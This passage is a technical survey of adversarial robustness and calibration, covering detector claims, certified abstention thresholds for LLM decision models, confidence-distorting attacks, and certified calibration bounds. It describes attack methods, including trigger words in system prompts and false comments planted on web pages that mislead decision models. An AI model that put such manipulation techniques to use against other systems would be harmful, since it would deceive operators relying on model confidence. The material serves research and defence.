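robust accuracy with detection ≥ 1 − (ordinary error rate + false alarm rate + missed attack rate)

For a CIFAR-10 detector by Raghuram and colleagues (2021), this is 1 − (0.05 + 0.20 + 0.19) = 0.56 at a straight-line distance of 4. The best classifier he knew of had an accuracy of only 10% at a distance of 2. Some of his other comparisons were:

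| Dataset and year of the detector | Largest change ε | Claimed accuracy with detection at ε | Best classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2018 | Distance 4.2 | At least 99% | 72% |
| CIFAR-10, 2019 | Distance 2.9 | At least 75% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10, 2018 | 20/255 for each value | At least 81% | 59% |
| ImageNet, 2017 | 10/255 for each value | At least 76% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10, 2019 | 8/255 for each value | At least 66% | 79% |
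| ImageNet, 2019 | 2/255 for each value | At least 30% | 55% |

For 12 of the 14 detectors, the claims implied a classifier better than any known at the time. The exceptions were the detectors of Roth and colleagues and of Jha and colleagues. None of the 12 groups had mentioned such a breakthrough, and stronger attacks later broke many of the detectors.

The claims were inflated mainly because the testing was weak. Most of the developers had used fixed attacks that ignored the detector, then concluded that it would withstand all attacks of the same size. Raghuram and colleagues adapted their attack to the detector, but on MNIST they claimed at least 74% at a distance of 8.9, which is more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker who can change an image that much can replace a 3 with a real 8, so no detector could achieve the claimed figure.

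The results of Stutz and colleagues pass the same check. At a straight-line distance of 2, their CIFAR-10 network avoided confident errors on 48% of images, which implies a slow classifier with at most about 48% accuracy at a distance of 1. Such a classifier would not be a breakthrough, since Tramèr lists known classifiers with 66% accuracy at a distance of 0.85 and 36% at 1.35. This makes their result much easier to believe than the more impressive results of many broken detectors.

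The clearest support for the factor of two comes from *certified* defences, which include a proof that no change within the radius can cause an error. On CIFAR-10, a certified classifier achieved 39% accuracy at 4/255 and a certified detector 37% at 8/255. At double those radii, 8/255 and 16/255, the figures were 33% and 32%. Tramèr cautions that the theorem is less informative here, because unlimited computation would help to certify classifiers by making it possible to check every point in the region.

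### What the theorem leaves open

Nobody has found a fast version of the construction, and Tramèr doubts that his approach can yield one. A fast and robust detector could therefore exist for a task on which every robust classifier is slow. Researchers have used cryptography to construct artificial tasks on which learning a robust classifier is computationally hard, but the theorem does not show that learning a robust detector is also hard on them.

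The theorem also applies only when the size of a change behaves like a distance. If an attacker may cover one patch of a photograph with anything, two such changes can alter opposite corners, and together they don't fit in one patch. The step in the proof that adds ε/2 and ε/2 then fails. A similar problem arises when an attacker may only append text to a message, because the attacker can add a sentence but can't delete it. The bird-or-bicycle contest set no radius, so the theorem gives no estimate of how hard it would have been to win.

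The converse also requires a point halfway between two inputs, a condition Tramèr does not state. Such a point exists for images if pixel values can be any number, but not always for text. Suppose distance is the number of replaced words and ε is 1. A classifier that is robust up to distance 1/2 only has to be right on the original message, because every other message is at least one word away. The detector built from it would answer every message and could be wrong if someone replaced one word.

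### Abstention in decision models

Software that uses decision models in 2026 depends heavily on thresholds, and researchers have begun to look for ones with a guarantee. Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, studied abstention when inputs change, using open language models from the Qwen3 family as decision models. They aim to limit the error rate among the answers that the software acts on:

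P(answer is wrong | the model answers) ≤ α

Their method replaces confidence with a risk score, which a simple statistical model computes from signals such as the highest probability, its lead over the second-highest and the number of options. They choose a threshold for this score by testing candidates on labelled examples, from the strictest to the most permissive. A candidate passes if the examples show, with 90% assurance, that the error rate among answers is below α. They stop at the first failure and use the last threshold that passed. With α = 0.10, a candidate that lets the model answer 100 examples passes if at most five of the answers are wrong. If no candidate passes, the model abstains on everything.

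The limit then holds with at least 90% probability if the labelled examples and the later inputs are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of the combined data is equally likely. Random draws from one unchanging stream of messages satisfy this. Saeed and colleagues certify a separate threshold for each kind of input they have labelled examples of, and use a stricter one for inputs that resemble none of those kinds. They state that no such guarantee is possible for unseen shifts, so they measured how often the limit failed.

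They tested each model three times on nine kinds of changed input, including new subjects, different proportions of right answers and reworded options, which makes 27 tests. The table compares their method with a threshold on plain confidence certified by the same procedure, with α = 0.10.

| Model and score | Tests with an error rate above 10% | Inputs answered | Average error rate among answers |
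|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters, plain confidence | 15 of 27 | 43.4% | 16.0% |
| 0.6 billion parameters, full method | 4 of 27 | 33.3% | 5.2% |
| 4 billion parameters, plain confidence | 5 of 27 | 55.5% | 7.7% |
| 4 billion parameters, full method | 6 of 27 | 60.1% | 6.2% |

If the guarantee had carried over to the changed inputs, there should have been at most about three failures in 27 tests, apart from chance variation in the test sets. The full method came fairly close to this with the smaller model and did much better than plain confidence, but it had no such advantage with the larger model. At a stricter limit of 5%, it abstained on almost all the changed inputs with both models, which keeps the error rate low but leaves the operator with almost no automation.

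Some changes were too severe for any threshold to work. On customer questions with 77 possible intents and on financial news with 20 topics, 30% to 60% of the answers the smaller model was most confident about (the top 5%) were wrong. When Saeed and colleagues removed the right option from the list, the full method abstained on only about 40% of the questions with either model, so the software would have acted on a wrong answer in the other 60%.

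None of these tests involved an attacker. An attacker would be harder to guard against, because choosing inputs for their effect on the model breaks exchangeability. Saeed and colleagues also monitor the stream for unusual patterns, for example by comparing the mix of predicted labels in the last 50 inputs with the usual mix. This can reveal a change that affects many inputs, but one manipulated message among 50 would hardly alter the mix. *JevBreak* (Birur, Kumar and colleagues, October 2026) reported that confidence thresholds do not reliably screen out manipulated answers from decision models, and that operators need to measure each model's robustness separately.

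## Calibration error under attack, and how it is bounded

Abstaining helps an operator only when the classifier's confidence is informative, so an attacker may distort the confidence without changing the answer. The possible damage depends on how much calibration error small input changes can cause.

### Worst-case calibration error

Take N labelled inputs and let an attacker change each of them by at most ε. The *worst-case calibration error* is the largest ECE that the attacker can produce:

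max of ECE(x₁ + δ₁, …, x_N + δ_N) over all changes with ‖δₙ‖ ≤ ε

Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, define it this way for straight-line distance.

Robust accuracy ignores confidence, so it can miss this kind of damage completely. Suppose a classifier with two labels answers ten inputs with confidence 0.8 and is right on eight of them, so its ECE is zero. An attacker cannot change any of the ten answers but can move each confidence to any value between 0.55 and 0.95. The attacker lowers it to 0.55 on the eight right answers and raises it to 0.95 on the two wrong ones:

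ECE = 0.8 × |1 − 0.55| + 0.2 × |0 − 0.95| = 0.36 + 0.19 = 0.55

Robust accuracy is still 80%. But with a threshold of 0.9, the software used to pass all ten inputs to a person, and now it acts on only the two wrong answers.

A low worst-case calibration error would give an operator something that ordinary calibration does not. As long as τ lies on the edge of a bin, confident errors make up at most (1 − τ) + ECE of any set of answers, including answers to attacked inputs. It follows that

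share of inputs with a confident error under attack ≤ (1 − τ) + worst-case calibration error

With τ = 0.99 and a worst-case error of 0.02, an attacker could cause confident errors on at most 3% of the inputs. However, an attacker who also chooses which inputs to send could send only inputs from that 3%. Like ordinary ECE, this measure needs to be paired with one that rewards informative confidence, since the shop's base-rate program has a worst-case error of zero.

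### Attacks that keep the answer

Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, studied attacks that distort confidence and reject any change that would alter the answer. If p is the probability of the original answer and p′ the next highest, the attacks have these objectives:

- To lower confidence, make p − p′ as small as possible.
- To raise confidence, make 1 − p as small as possible.
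- To do the most damage to calibration, lower confidence on right answers and raise it on wrong ones. The attacker has to know which are which.
- To make confidence meaningless, move it to a random value on each input.

For a classifier with accuracy q and K labels, the most damaging combination can raise the ECE to at most 1 − q/K. In the example with ten inputs, this maximum is 1 − 0.8/2 = 0.6.

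Obadinma and colleagues attacked a ResNet and a vision transformer, a newer design without convolutions. They changed each pixel value by at most 0.05 and used only the probabilities that each network returned. The table gives the ECE.

| Network and images | Accuracy | Before | Confidence lowered | Confidence raised | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 88.1% | 0.052 | 0.540 | 0.124 | 0.606 |
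| ResNet, traffic signs | 97.2% | 0.019 | 0.396 | 0.029 | 0.419 |
| Transformer, CIFAR-100 | 93.5% | 0.064 | 0.572 | 0.043 | 0.616 |
| Transformer, traffic signs | 94.7% | 0.040 | 0.459 | 0.029 | 0.519 |

ECE is a poor guide to the danger of these attacks. By this measure, raising confidence looks almost harmless, and it even improved the transformer's ECE because the transformer had been underconfident. But on CIFAR-100 this attack raised the ResNet's average confidence to 0.996. At most 4% of the answers can therefore have had confidence below 0.9, while about 12% were wrong, so roughly two thirds or more of the errors must have had confidence of at least 0.9. Lowering confidence raises ECE far more, but its main effect is to send correct answers to a person for review.

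Raising confidence was also harder than lowering it. From a starting confidence of about 0.9 on CIFAR-100, the attack took an average of 8.5 queries to lower the ResNet's confidence by ten points and 36.5 to raise it by the same amount. For the transformer, the averages were 20 and 884.

These attacks are difficult to notice because they leave accuracy unchanged, and detectors built for ordinary attacks did much worse on them. One detector perfectly separated ordinary attacks on CIFAR-100 from clean images, but against attacks that only raised confidence its score fell to 0.52, where 0.5 is chance. Emde and colleagues point out that an attacker might want the operator to notice. If a lender withdraws its credit model whenever the monitored calibration error jumps, an attacker can take the model out of service by forcing a jump.

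### Defences, and what robustness costs

Obadinma and colleagues then tested calibration methods and defences against the most damaging of their attacks. These are the results on CIFAR-100, for a ResNet except in the last two rows:

| Method | Accuracy | ECE before | ECE under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1% | 0.052 | 0.606 |
| Temperature scaling | 88.0% | 0.034 | 0.643 |
| Splines (a flexible correction of the confidence) | 87.6% | 0.020 | 0.681 |
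| Adversarial training | 79.0% | 0.035 | 0.431 |
| Training on calibration attacks | 84.2% | 0.048 | 0.504 |
| Altering the scores to mislead the attacker's search | 88.0% | 0.038 | 0.225 |
| Compression scaling | 88.0% | 0.051 | 0.218 |
| Top-ranked RobustBench network | 69.0% | 0.137 | 0.248 |
| Third-ranked RobustBench network | 62.2% | 0.190 | 0.209 |

The method with the best calibration before the attack had the worst calibration during it. Temperature scaling also did slightly worse under attack than no correction. Both methods fit the confidence to ordinary inputs without making it harder for an attacker to change.

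*Compression scaling*, which Obadinma and colleagues designed for this purpose, had the lowest ECE among the ResNets. It squeezes all confidences into the top three or four of 15 bins. With three bins, no answer gets a confidence below 0.8, so an attacker can make the right answers underconfident by at most 20 points. But any threshold up to 0.8 then accepts every answer. An operator can still reject the lowest-ranked answers by setting a higher threshold, though this fails if an attack has reversed the ranking. With the defence that misleads the attacker's search, harmful changes may still exist even though this attack fails to find them, as with the extremely miscalibrated text classifiers described earlier.

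Attacks affected the RobustBench networks least, but those networks were badly calibrated even without an attack. Emde and colleagues found the same trade-off with their own attacks, which keep the label fixed. On ImageNet, changes of at most 2/255 raised an ordinary network's ECE from 0.037 to 0.472, but raised an adversarially trained network's only from 0.090 to 0.135. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network had an ECE of 0.207 without any attack, which is worse than the ordinary network's 0.188 under the most harmful attack they tried. An operator who expects few attacks might reasonably prefer the ordinary network on CIFAR-10.

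### Graphs, language models and decision models

A *graph neural network* classifies the nodes of a network, such as accounts linked by payments, partly based on their neighbours. An attacker can add or remove links. *The Confidence Trap* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a fraudster who connects to trusted accounts so that the classifier becomes more confident that the fraudster's account is legitimate.

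When Dang and colleagues transferred the image attacks to graphs, raising confidence to nearly 1 worked immediately, but lowering it often failed. A link is either present or absent, so the attacker cannot make a tiny change, and changing a single link could raise the second label's probability above the first's. Many attempts on nodes with a confidence around 0.55 ended without any permitted change. They therefore gave the attack a new objective, which pulls all the probabilities towards equality instead of closing the gap between the top two. If a change flips the label, the attack switches to restoring it. The attack also keeps several partial solutions instead of always taking the best next link. They report that this substantially increased the ECE of graph networks while preserving accuracy, in tests with five calibration methods and four datasets.

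They also present a theoretical result that more accurate networks, and networks with more classes, are more vulnerable. A simple calculation supports this. If an attacker lowers every confidence to its minimum of 1/K, a K-class classifier with accuracy q has an ECE of q − 1/K. At 90% accuracy, that is 0.4 with two classes and 0.8 with ten. This kind of vulnerability is not a reason to prefer a less accurate classifier, because the extra calibration error is entirely underconfidence.

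Language models can also state a confidence in words, for example "B, 80%". In *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, Obadinma and Zhu (2025) attacked models including Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5-turbo, which are now old. They replaced words with synonyms, introduced typing errors and added strings of trigger words, choosing the changes to lower the stated confidence. Average confidence fell by up to 30%, and in some settings every originally correct answer changed, although the attacks did not target the answers. Most of the defences they tried did not help or made matters worse. The trigger words worked best in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer writes, where they affect every later question.

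An attacker can reverse a ranking by confidence without knowing the right answers. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) describes an attack that lowers high confidences and raises low ones. If confidence ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one 70% of the time, exactly reversing the order would reduce this to 30%. In the experiments, the attack brought the figure below 50% in all 24 combinations of model, dataset and way of reading the confidence. The more informative the original confidence is, the better such an attacker can use it to reverse the ranking.

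Attacks on decision models usually aim to change the answer, and the calibration error then comes from confident mistakes. In *Too Fast to Doubt?*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave four of these models, including two versions of Jev, 1,440 simple tasks on artificial web pages. One page listed A = 2 and B = 3 and asked whether A is greater than B. An attacker could edit only a comment on the page, and used it to state either a false result or a false interpretation, such as that A stood for −2 and B for −3. The models' average ECE was 0.026 on clean pages, 0.367 with false results and 0.361 with false interpretations. In six of the eight combinations of model and attack, most of the answers that changed from right to wrong had a confidence of at least 0.8, and raising the confidence threshold for accepting answers sometimes increased the error rate among those accepted.

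Telling the models to treat such comments with caution made false results less likely to succeed, but it made false interpretations more likely to succeed against three of the four. Brief reasoning helped much more. On 48 matched tasks, OpenAI's Luna Decisions answered 38.5% of the attacked pages correctly. GPT-6 Luna, which is built on the same base model but wrote fewer than 30 tokens of reasoning on average, answered 95.8% correctly and took 1.94 seconds instead of 0.29.

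### Guaranteed limits on a single confidence

An attack can show only that the worst-case calibration error is at least as large as the error it found. An upper limit requires a proof that covers every allowed change. Emde and colleagues build one on *randomised smoothing*, which replaces a classifier's answer on an image with an average over many noisy copies:

1. Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value in the image. Repeat this many times (they used 100,000 copies).
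2. Run the original classifier on each copy.
3. Return the label that wins most often, and use the average probabilities for the confidence.

If an attacker moves the image slightly, the new cloud of noisy copies overlaps heavily with the old one, so the averages cannot change much. If z is the smoothed confidence and the attacker moves the image by a straight-line distance of at most R, the new confidence lies between

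Φ(Φ⁻¹(z) − R/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(z) + R/σ)

where Φ is again the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. With z = 0.9, σ = 0.25 and R = 0.125, the limits are 0.78 and 0.96. A similar formula gives a radius within which the label cannot change. As *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) notes, the bound depends only on the smoothed probability, the noise level and the radius, so it holds for any network.

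The averages come from a finite sample, so the guarantee has a small chance of failing, which Emde and colleagues set at 0.1%. The radius is also small. A distance of 0.125, spread evenly over a small colour photograph, changes each value by about half an 8-bit step.

### From single confidences to a whole test set

Once the labels are fixed, the worst case for the Brier score is easy to find. The attacker lowers the confidence of every right answer to its lower limit l and raises that of every wrong answer to its upper limit u:

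largest Brier score = average of (1 − l)² over right answers and u² over wrong answers

Suppose a classifier gives one right answer with confidence 0.9 and one wrong answer with confidence 0.7, and smoothing guarantees that an attack within radius R can't change either label. Without an attack, the Brier score is (0.1² + 0.7²)/2 = 0.25. With σ = 0.25 and R = 0.125, an attack can lower the right answer's confidence to 0.783 and raise the wrong one's to 0.847. The largest possible Brier score is therefore (0.217² + 0.847²)/2 = 0.38.

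The same confidences don't necessarily give the largest ECE, because errors in opposite directions cancel within a bin. With four bins of equal width, the two original confidences fall in different bins, and the ECE is (0.1 + 0.7)/2 = 0.40. After the attack, the confidences 0.783 and 0.847 both fall in the top bin, where accuracy is 0.5 and average confidence is 0.815, so the ECE drops to 0.315. The attacker can get a higher ECE, about 0.48, by raising the wrong answer's confidence only to just below 0.75, which keeps the two confidences in separate bins.

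Finding the worst ECE therefore means choosing a bin for every prediction and a confidence within that bin. This is a *mixed-integer program*, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. If each of 2,000 predictions can reach just two bins, the number of possible assignments has about 600 digits. Emde and colleagues use a solver that finds a bad assignment within minutes but may miss the worst one, so they call the result an approximate certificate. The result can be too low for that reason, or too high because there may be no real change to the image that reaches the limits smoothing allows.

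The worst-case ECE can be bounded without a solver. Splitting bins never lowers the ECE, so the worst case is at most the average over all answers of 1 − l for right ones and u for wrong ones, which is 0.53 in the example. This bound is very loose for a well-calibrated classifier with many answers of middling confidence.

The bounds widen quickly as the radius grows. The next table gives the best CIFAR-10 values among networks whose *certified accuracy* (the share of images with a provably stable and correct label) was close to the highest achieved. *Calibration training* is further training on images altered to maximise the calibration error.

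| Radius | Certified accuracy | ECE bound, adversarial training | ECE bound, calibration training | Brier bound, adversarial training | Brier bound, calibration training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83–86% | 0.109 | 0.101 | 0.087 | 0.088 |
| 0.2 | 74–78% | 0.278 | 0.272 | 0.109 | 0.107 |
| 0.5 | 56–59% | 0.493 | 0.422 | 0.289 | 0.209 |
| 1.0 | 35–38% | 0.564 | 0.471 | 0.363 | 0.249 |

At a radius of 0.5, which is little more than two 8-bit steps per value, even the better ECE bound allows the confidence to be off by 42 points on average. The bounds also cover only predictions whose labels smoothing can guarantee, so they exclude the images that are easiest to attack. Some of the gain from calibration training comes from training for longer. Further adversarial training gave almost the same ECE bound as calibration training at a radius of 0.5 (0.427), but calibration training was clearly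 better at a radius of 1, where further adversarial training gave 0.517. On ImageNet, calibration training gained only one or two points.

Robustness and calibration also conflict here, but only for large changes to the input. Networks with higher certified accuracy had better calibration bounds at small radii but worse ones at large radii. Emde and colleagues suggest that certified accuracy benefits from a wide margin between the top two labels, which can make a network overconfident.

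### CalCErt and finished networks

Smoothing alters the classifier and multiplies the cost of each answer. Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026), in *CalCErt*, propose a bound for a finished medical image classifier that requires no retraining. For each confidence bin they compute

gap under attack ≤ gap on clean images + √(ln(2/α) / 2m) + L × R

Here m is the number of images in the bin, α is 0.05, and L is the maximum rate at which the confidence changes under a small change to any of those images. The bound applies to images far enough from the bin's edges that an attack should not move them out of it. With a clean gap of 0.03, 200 images, L = 1 and R = 0.1, the bound is 0.03 + 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.23.

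Fillioux and colleagues tested the bound at R = 0.1 on 11 medical tasks, using four attacks and random noise. On the eight tasks where the test images resembled the images used to compute the bound, it held in 90% to 99% of the bins. Using the calibration error measured on perturbed images as the bound worked in fewer than half. But the bound was loose, differing from the measured gap by an average of 0.32 to 0.50 for the two smaller transformers. On the other three tasks, which had a shift between the two sets of images, the bound held much less often, and with a ResNet it held in only 23% of the bins under two of the attacks.

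A strict guarantee would not fail even this often on familiar images. CalCErt is not strict, because L is the slope at the original image and the confidence can change faster nearby. Extreme overconfidence can therefore make a fragile network look safe. Suppose a network with two labels has a confidence of 0.9999, so its scores differ by 9.2, and a move of one unit can change that difference by 100. The confidence is almost flat at the image itself, so L × R is only 0.001 when R is 0.1. But a move of 0.1 can change the difference by 10, which is enough to flip the answer.

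The bound also has a gap at low confidence. If the top two labels have probabilities of 0.41 and 0.40, a tiny change to the input can swap them, making a correct answer wrong while barely changing the confidence. The square-root term accounts for chance variation in a finite sample, but not for an attacker who causes many such swaps. Fillioux and colleagues describe their work as exploratory and note that nearly empty bins and steep slopes can make the bound too large to be useful.

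### What a certificate leaves out

Even a strict certificate covers only changes up to its radius, in its own distance measure. *Position* (2025) describes smoothing as a guarantee against additive perturbations, meaning numbers added to pixel values. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees or covering one corner with a sticker usually changes it by much more than 0.5 in straight-line distance, although a person would still give it the same label. The guarantee also doesn't cover the false comments that misled the decision models, because they are not additions to pixel values.

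A certificate for a test set also covers only the neighbourhoods of the images in that set. Smoothing can give bounds for a new image when it arrives, but they guarantee that the answer is stable, not that it is correct. If a smoothed classifier was trained without images of brown pandas and labels one a bear with confidence 0.95, smoothing can certify that no small change to the image will alter the label or lower the confidence very far. The certificate then covers a confident error on a legitimate input, which an attacker can cause with an unaltered photograph.
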